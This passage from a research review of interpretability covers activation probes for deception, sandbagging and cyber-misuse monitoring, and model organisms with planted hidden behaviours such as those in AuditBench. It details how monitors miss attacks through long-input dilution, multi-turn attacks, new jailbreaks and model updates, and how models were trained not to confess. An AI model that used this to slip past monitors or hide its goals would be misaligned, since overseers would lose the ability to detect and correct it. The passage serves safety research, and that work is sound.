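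To find out how well a probe could transfer, they used labelled target data to pick the most helpful components. A probe trained on the role-play data but restricted to about 15 of these components scored 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging. The original activations therefore contained the information needed for transfer, but the ordinary probe had relied on other components.

A practical remedy has to choose the components without target labels. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and had it rate how likely the contrast was to carry over to other settings. A probe using the 19 best-rated components scored 0.88 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the version that used target labels. On sandbagging it scored only 0.66, closing 25% of the gap. On a third dataset, the original probe had already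 scored 0.87, which left little room for improvement. The method is promising for one kind of shift, but all the results come from one model and one training dataset.

The other remedy changes the labels. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect a model's wrong answers to trivia questions. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe trained on "right" and "wrong" labels can learn to measure length. The researchers therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with either word, so length no longer predicted the label.

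The usual labels gave better results on the training dataset in two of the three models, but the new labels did better on new datasets in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was on Gemma 2 2B, where the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on one dataset, and some gains were much smaller. The two methods also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.

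Small neural networks also transferred better than linear probes in five of six cases. In the sixth, the probe that subtracts averages did best on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.57 for the neural network. That probe had the lowest score of the four on validation data from the training domain (0.54), so nobody would have picked it in advance. The neural networks' transfer scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, which is better than guessing but too low to trust the probes on individual answers.

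*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception instead of seeking one general probe. In 8 of the 16 cases, the matching probe was among the three best at detecting its own type, which is more than the three cases expected by chance but far from reliable. Some lies seem to need their own training examples. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a benchmark dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge. Of the three probes tested on it, only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies, while those trained on other honest and deceptive statements failed.

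### Whether SAE features transfer better

SAE features might help researchers avoid shortcuts. If one feature represents harmful intent and another represents bullet points, a researcher can build a probe from the first and leave out the second. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 Anthropic study, reported some encouraging observations, which it called very preliminary. Features that an SAE had learned from text alone also responded to images, and a feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to abstract discussion of them and to flawed code.

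Most direct comparisons have since favoured ordinary probes over SAE probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two on 113 classification datasets, eight of which had versions with shifted inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On the shifted data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.02 on one task where SAE probes had done poorly and by 0.05 on another, so spurious features were only part of the problem.

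Smith and colleagues found the same pattern for harmful intent. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and also worked on new examples from the same source, but did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new data than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

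Fomin's newer result supports the same conclusion. When each dataset was held out in turn, the SAE probe scored 0.838 and the ordinary probe scored 0.912. The two probes used different layers, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the ordinary probe did about equally well at the SAE's layer.

Results for more abstract concepts are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. On questions about a supplied passage, the best single features were about 80% accurate and ordinary probes about 90%. The accuracy of both varied widely on new datasets. Some features matched the ordinary probe on a similar reading task and beat it on questions about celebrities, but did badly on yes/no questions.

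The SAE contained good features for several of the new datasets, but the usual search, which picks the features that work best on the training data, did not find them. Combining more features improved accuracy on the training domain but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. Someone with labelled examples from the new domain can search for features there, but could also use those examples to train an ordinary probe.

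*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why linear probes and SAEs can both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. A linear probe can separate the combinations it has seen and still fail on a new one, because of interference from concepts that did not occur together in training. SAEs are meant to separate the overlapping concepts, but in controlled experiments with known directions, they learned substantially wrong ones. When given the true directions, a slower method that solves for the active concepts separately for each input identified those concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. This suggests that the idea behind SAEs could work if researchers found better ways to learn the directions.

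The negative results have at least one clear exception. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal information generalized much better from synthetic training data to real data than other probes. Goodfire is an interpretability company describing its own product work, but the result is a good reason to test both SAE and other probes when the training data are synthetic.

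SAE features have been more consistently useful for finding out which shortcuts a dataset contains. They led Smith and colleagues to the formatting differences that they removed, including a tendency for prompts in one dataset to end in brackets. Because the ordinary probes then trained on the corrected data, the comparison slightly understates what the SAEs contributed. Fomin uses them to check each feature's "retention", the lowest value of

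feature's weight with one dataset left out ÷ feature's weight with all datasets

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when the researcher leaves out a collection of emails, its retention is at most 0.1, and it probably helps the probe recognise emails rather than attacks. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. Kantamneni and colleagues caution that simpler methods can find many of the same problems, so a team without a suitable SAE can still check its data.

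## Moving from test sets to real use

Many harm probes fail on public datasets, and a deployed monitor faces more varied inputs than those datasets contain. Inputs can run to a million tokens, conversations have many turns, and nearly all requests are harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes for these conditions. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag inputs that ask for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to identify because security professionals and ordinary programmers often ask for similar things.

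### How the Gemini study split its data

The training set contained short attacks, a few attacks spread over several turns, ordinary traffic, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation set, which the team used to choose each probe's random seed and alarm threshold, contained only short attacks and ordinary short traffic. Four of the test set's nine parts had no counterpart in the training set: harmless long inputs, long attacks, known jailbreaks, and new jailbreaks written by a language model.

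No prompt appeared in more than one split. Ordinary training traffic came from one Google product, and ordinary validation and test traffic came from another. The team set the threshold on validation traffic that contained no coding requests, then measured false alarms on test traffic that contained only coding requests. A similar change in traffic happens when a monitor is deployed.

The team made long inputs by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. They discarded 1,711 of 2,147 candidate attacks because the underlying request matched one in the training data. Without this step, a probe could have scored well by recognising familiar requests.

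### Short harmful passages in long inputs

The simplest probe in the study scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·x_j

Here x_j is the activation at token j, w is the probe's direction and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, that harmless tokens score −1, and that the alarm sounds above 0. On its own, the request scores 5. With 980 harmless tokens around it, the score is

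(20 × 5 + 980 × (−1)) ÷ 1,000 = −0.88

and the alarm stays silent. The maximum over tokens is 5 in both cases.

In the tests, the averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, still missed 88% of the long ones. Its weights have to add up to 1, so enough harmless text can dilute the signal.

Taking the maximum produces more false alarms on longer inputs, because each additional harmless token could score above the threshold. If one harmless token in 100,000 does so, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token input triggers a false alarm 1% of the time and a harmless 900,000-token input almost always does. Three of the study's probes that took a plain maximum missed at most 0.4% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of harmless long inputs.

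Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise probe for further experiments. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. In the example, with equal weights, a run inside the harmful request averages 5, while a run with one stray token scoring 5 and nine harmless tokens averages −0.4. The probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs, although it was trained only on short inputs.

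### Error rates by type of input

The table gives error rates in per cent for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify the same inputs.

| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
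| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Security questions, short | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security questions, several turns | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
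| New jailbreaks | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| **Weighted overall error** | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Adding long inputs to the training data cut the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 88% to 1.3%. Its results on multi-turn attacks and new jailbreaks also improved, but by much less. The extra data made training 22 times as expensive, so the team looked for a design that could learn from short inputs alone. They conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and diverse training data.

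Multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks remained hard to detect. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. Its training set included only 41 of them, against 1,928 short attacks, so more examples might help. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both multi-turn attacks and new jailbreaks but still missed many. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

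The overall error can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. An earlier version of the metric gave missed attacks a fifth of their current weight. On that version, the attention probe beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an error of 0.94% against 1.32%, while missing 92% of long attacks.

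Ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the problem either. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public classification datasets, using Gemma 2 9B and no deliberate shift between training and test data. The attention probe was among the best in these tests, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. Someone choosing a design from those results could easily have picked one that misses nearly all long attacks.

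The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from live use. Its long inputs are also artificial. A harmful passage in a real document may be less distinct from the surrounding text than a request placed among code files.

### Consulting a language model when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. The best combination sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini, although an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. Its error was lower than that of the probe or Gemini alone, but the error bars were wide.

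The share would probably differ in live traffic, since it depends on how many inputs fall between the thresholds. The combination also cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the averaging probe gave a long attack a very low score, the language model would never receive it. The combination therefore needs its own test on each kind of input, even if the language model does well alone.

### Explaining unexpected behaviour

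Developers also use interpretability tools to explain why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, over 90% of them from real chatbot conversations.
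2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

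Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into a prediction test. A second agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Further filtering for clear, reproducible causes left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma.

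Some agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. The third tool, an SAE, listed the most active features with their labels. The AUROCs were:

| Predicting agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
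|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. The tools did not help on a second target model, Qwen3 8B, either. The same kinds of tools had helped agents in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours, but they did not help with behaviours that arose naturally.

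The autoencoder's descriptions contained a clue in favour of the proposed cause for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that did not. In 479 cases where the edit mattered, an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour appeared only three times. The agent could mostly get the information in these clues from the conversation, and adding them to its predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001. Without the conversation-only comparison, the tool could have looked useful.

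The study has several limits. It excluded steering and patching, because an agent that can intervene on the model could more or less run the experiment it is supposed to predict. The behaviours were mostly simple, and the filters tended to keep those with a clear cause, although the unfiltered claims gave the same result. It is also unknown how well a perfect tool could have done.

Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to study questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. The tools could work better on more sophisticated behaviours, which may have clearer internal representations. The result is still discouraging, and Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as "suggestive evidence". They also note that most system-card case studies lack a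 comparison with someone who read only the transcript.

### When the traffic changes

A realistic test of a monitor also has to use the threshold that will apply in deployment. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions in a tool's output. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the exact detection rate is uncertain. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

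Part of the difficulty is that agents give a monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each check has a false-alarm rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a task involves 10 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is about 40%. Checks within one task are usually similar, which would lower this figure, so the operator has to measure directly how often a task triggers a false alarm.

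Harmful sessions can also be harder to detect in real traffic than in synthetic data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on Reflection AI's Beam model. At a threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, it detected 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions, even though deployment data made up over half of the training conversations. When the threshold was loosened to 5%, the gap narrowed, with detection rates of 97.8% and 92.5%.

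False alarm rates varied just as much. At the 5% threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from an outside dataset, 6.9% of harmless deployment sessions and about 19% of harmless sessions from one data vendor, though the last figure is imprecise. Detection also declined later in long synthetic sessions, but the content of the sessions also changed, so length may not be the cause.

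An operator who knows the error rates for each kind of input can reweight them when the mix changes, but has to take new measurements for a new kind of input. Estimating the detection rate is particularly hard because harmful requests are rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor has the selected Gemini probe's error rates on short inputs, then out of a million inputs it would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. About 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

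Labelling 10,000 random inputs would give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but would find only about one harmful request. Reviewing only flagged inputs would never reveal what the monitor misses. The operator can sample more heavily just above and below the threshold, and keep a set of known harmful inputs in each length and format. The operator needs to add to that set as users start to send new kinds of input.

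### When the model changes

A model update can make a probe unreliable even if the traffic stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes and retested them after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning does far more damage than quantisation.

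The damage depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information had large drops in performance in 57% of cases across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusal. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was mostly still there in a different form. Duan could often avoid retraining by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which requires no labels. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

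Checking AUROC after a model update is not enough to confirm that a probe's threshold still works, because AUROC stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and then switched to another public version of each model. In 11 of 18 cases the false-alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

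In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Shire and Kim replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with the instruction-following version. Between two releases of the instruction-following version, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%. Duan's criteria, which rely on AUROC, would not have flagged either drop in performance.

An operator can easily restore the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and picking the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cases from the first part of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the rate back to almost exactly its target. But the stored prompts must still resemble current traffic, and the operator can't use them to measure how many attacks the monitor now misses. Measuring that requires labelled harmful prompts of every kind that matters. For the Gemini probes, the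 operator would have to rerun all nine test sets on each new version of the model and check how many inputs now fall between the two thresholds.

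## Testing methods on models with planted behaviours

When a model behaves unexpectedly in ordinary use, nobody knows the true explanation, so it is hard to tell whether an interpretability tool has found it. Researchers get around this by planting a behaviour. They train a model to have, say, a secret political loyalty, give the model to an investigator who has not been told about it, and check the investigator's answer. These models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of humans.

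The source is a model with a planted behaviour, and the target is a model that learned a behaviour in normal training. Karvonen and colleagues' results with behaviours from real conversations already give some reason to doubt the transfer from source to target.

### Early successes

In an auditing game, teams compete to find out what is wrong with a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The tools available included sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

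Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a model trained to play the word game Taboo by helping the user guess "tree" without saying it. An activation oracle identified both the game and the word from the model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a weakness of such tests. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, in which case its answer may tell us no more than we could learn by reading the transcript.

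### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data about a single topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how visible the results can be. They ran 33 model organisms and the original models on 10,000 passages of web text, and for each of the first five token positions computed

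δ = average of (fine-tuned model's activation − original model's activation)

The passages were unrelated to the planted behaviours, but δ still revealed the behaviours. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, δ translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced a cake recipe.

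An AI agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. With δ but no prompts, the agent identified the topic for 82%. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to δ identified it for 39%.

However, ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

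Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated text for every ten about the planted topic. It also made one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, less likely to accept the false facts, so the traces may have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

Traces like these are sometimes realistic. Cloud and Slocum note in *narrow finetuning is different* (2025) that companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, and that a model with a tendency to scheme might show signs of it even in unrelated contexts. A tool that relies on such traces could be useful for both kinds of model, but one should not expect the same success rate for a behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training.

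### AuditBench

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour is planted in four versions, one for each combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess.

Both planting methods use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text. One method trains the model on chats in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and the other on synthetic documents, here 40,000 invented reports that describe it. To discourage confessions, Sheshadri and colleagues used either more supervised fine-tuning or a method called KTO, which also penalises examples of confessing.

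An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on synthetic documents and given supervised training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on chats and then with KTO.

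The value of interpretability tools also depended on the group. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups trained with KTO. The best tool overall, which did not use activations, had a second language model write many text openings for the target to continue. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

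A researcher who tested only the easiest group would therefore have recommended tools that did harm elsewhere. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models, none of which were trained with KTO.

Another weakness of the comparison between groups is that the models do not all show their behaviours equally often. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3 14B, and found that only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. If a behaviour hardly ever appears, a tool's failure to find it is weak evidence against the tool.

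### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by making the behaviours about equally frequent before comparing training methods. They planted three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of war. The base models were OLMo 2 1B, whose training data and code are public, and Gemma 3 1B.

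The researchers planted each behaviour in each base model in seven ways. Three used preference training, in which a model sees pairs of responses and learns to favour one. In the "integrated" version, the researchers repeated a normal preference-training stage with up to about 2.4% of the data changed to favour the behaviour. This imitates how a model might pick up a quirk from flawed training data. The other two added the preference training afterwards, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The remaining four methods used fine-tuning on either chats or synthetic documents, again with or without unrelated data. With some repeats, this produced 61 models.

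The researchers then made 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's responses. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a teacher can pass on traits to a student with the same base model even through seemingly unrelated data.

To match the strength of the behaviours, they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the models had similar values of

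expression rate = responses showing the behaviour ÷ responses to prompts on the relevant topic

The expression rates were roughly 30% for cakes, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Almost all the models in the main comparison were within six percentage points of the integrated version, but six points is a large difference when the rate is only 12%. Among the OLMo models, the rate for Italian food ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, so the highest rate was about 1.6 times the lowest.

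The behaviours almost never appeared on other topics. An AI investigator could rarely guess them from ordinary responses to unrelated prompts. The exception was the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the main results exclude those models.

### What the four techniques found

All four techniques start from the difference between a model's activations and those of an earlier version without the behaviour:

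- An activation oracle describes the difference in words, and an AI investigator uses the descriptions to guess the behaviour.
- For steering, the researchers add the difference to the activations while the model answers unrelated prompts, and the investigator compares the answers with normal ones.
- The logit lens converts the difference directly into the words it would make the model more likely to output. A judge that knows the behaviour picks out the relevant ones, and their total probability is the score.
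- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer.

The table shows how often the activation oracle led to a correct identification, averaged over behaviours and base models.

| Models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated preference training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
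| Students of models fine-tuned on chats | 28.9% |
| Students of models fine-tuned on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models with later preference training | 6.0% |
| Students of models with integrated preference training | 4.8% |

The row for synthetic documents excludes the submarine behaviour, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

Differences in the expression rate cannot explain gaps this large. With the logit lens, the integrated OLMo submarine model scored 0.03 in the last layer. The one fine-tuned only on submarine chats scored 0.69, even though its responses mentioned submarines slightly less often (75% against 81%).

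The ranking of training methods by how easy they made behaviours to find mostly changed from one behaviour to another, so researchers cannot reliably allow for the method when they read a score. Between base models, the rankings were similar for Italian food but quite different for cakes. Most consistently, integrated training ranked last or second to last with the oracle and with steering, but this did not hold for the logit lens on Italian food.

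Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviours either. Across eight comparisons between OLMo models, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, perhaps because Szablewski and colleagues kept the expression rate constant. About 36% of the chat dataset they used for mixing were duplicates, which may also have weakened the effect.

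Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were also usually harder to read than those trained on examples adapted from existing datasets. Retraining with the data in a different order made little difference, although the researchers tried this only with the cake models, where most scores were already low.

Distillation may hide behaviours because the student learns from a teacher model's ordinary responses and is not trained on the artificial text that planted the behaviour. This does not explain every case, since the oracle often succeeded on students whose teachers had no special training and only followed a prompt describing the behaviour. But those teachers also showed the behaviour on unrelated topics, in up to 12.5% of responses, which may have made their students easier to identify.

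### Realistic models are not always harder to read

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and measured how much of its general ability each had kept. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between its score and performance on a test of general knowledge. A low score can therefore mean that the fine-tuning damaged the model. This complicates the conclusion, suggested by the results for integrated training, that planted behaviours are easy to find because they are unrealistic and that more realistic ones will be harder to find.

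In the same study, researchers planted demographic biases in models that answer medical questions. Among models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens detected more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it detected less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, but their opposite signs make it hard to predict whether a more realistic model organism will be easier or harder to interpret.

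### Whether planted behaviours can still rank methods

A defender of model organisms can accept all this and still argue that absolute success rates matter little, because a tool that beats another on the same planted behaviours is probably the better tool.

Testing methods on models with planted behaviours is often reasonable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reworked AuditBench's honesty-steering tool, which is meant to make a model reveal its planted behaviour. The new version helped an investigator find 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. Such a large gain on the same models is good evidence that the new tool is better. But all those models were trained on synthetic documents, and AuditBench found such models easier to audit. The gain might be much smaller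 on models trained on chats.

AuditBench also found that interpretability tools beat plain questioning on one group of models but lost to it on others. A ranking of methods is therefore a finding about the models tested, and it needs the same evidence of transfer as any other finding.

The small size of the Lottery models is a more serious limitation. Models with a billion parameters are probably too simple for sophisticated deception, and a fondness for submarines may not resemble deception internally. The percentages could be very different in a large model. The broader result, that a method's success depends on how the behaviour was planted, is better supported because AuditBench found the same thing in models with 70 billion parameters.

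An auditor may also lack access to an earlier version of the model. Without it, the Lottery techniques generally did worse, and the oracle's scores for Italian food became nearly the same for all training methods. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, but if a behaviour developed gradually, there may be no version from just before it appeared.

### What a test suite should vary

A sound suite would plant several unrelated behaviours in at least two base models, using several training methods and more than one source of training data. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students of preference-trained models as hard cases that take fairly little compute to make. An integrated training run took about four hours on four high-end graphics cards, while adding a behaviour afterwards took about half an hour on one.

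Every model should show its behaviour at a similar, published rate and rarely outside the intended context. It also needs checks for general ability and for odd habits that fine-tuning may have introduced. Chat data mixed in to make a model more natural can create such habits. In one set of medical models, it raised the share of written reasoning in bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%. Wang, Bau and Wallace prefer to blend the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

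new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

In one model with an age bias, the behaviour was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but was too rare at 0.6 and below. Moving the weights back towards their original values also restored much of the medical accuracy lost in fine-tuning.

Researchers testing for hidden knowledge also need to check that the model still has it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trained models to deliberately underperform at finding hard security flaws in code. None of the models could fully describe the flaws when it was supposed to, partly because the original model could not find them reliably either. A tool that detects no hidden knowledge in such a model may therefore be correct.

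The suite should also include models with nothing planted, to measure false alarms. AuditBench's original honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Every tool should also be compared with a baseline in which the investigator can only talk to the model.

Evaluators should withhold some of the training methods from tool developers until the final test, just as a probe's designer holds out whole domains. They should then report results separately for each training method, because an overall average depends on how many models the suite contains from each method, and nobody knows which mix would best represent behaviours that arise naturally.

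## Looking for the same mechanism in other models

A suite of model organisms can show that a method works on several models, but the method may find something different in each. Whether two models share a mechanism depends on how "the same mechanism" is defined.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who studies Pythia 14M, a tiny language model, and finds two attention heads in layer 4 that track which adjectives belong to which noun. Head numbers do not carry over even to a retrained copy of the model, so the result can hold in other models only if it is described more broadly.

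### Five kinds of correspondence

In September 2025, Trott proposed five ways mechanisms in two models could correspond. The example claims below apply them to the imaginary adjective heads.

| Correspondence | What the models share | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Effect on behaviour | Disabling the heads makes both models attach adjectives to the wrong nouns |
| Developmental | Time of emergence in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training text |
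| Positional | Layer, or relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | Links to other components | The heads use the output of heads that attend to the previous token |
| Configurational | Geometry | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two mechanisms the same. Two heads that emerge at the same time in the same layer are not the same mechanism if they do different things. Similarities of the other four kinds add confidence that a match is real, and differences may help explain why models diverge.

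Induction heads meet four of the five criteria. When "Harry" recurs in a text that has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it again. Researchers have found such heads in models of various sizes. The heads appear at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they work with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott knows of no study that has tested whether their geometry matches across models.

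### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

Trott tried out the scheme on previous-token heads, which are about the simplest mechanism a language model can have. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with different random seeds. For every head he computed the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token:

score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

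Here A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. He then followed each run's highest-scoring head through 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

In all four model sizes, the score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

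The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the run. Their position varied even more across model sizes, though they showed some tendency towards the middle layers. When Trott measured previous-token attention in another way, the positional results changed but the developmental results did not.
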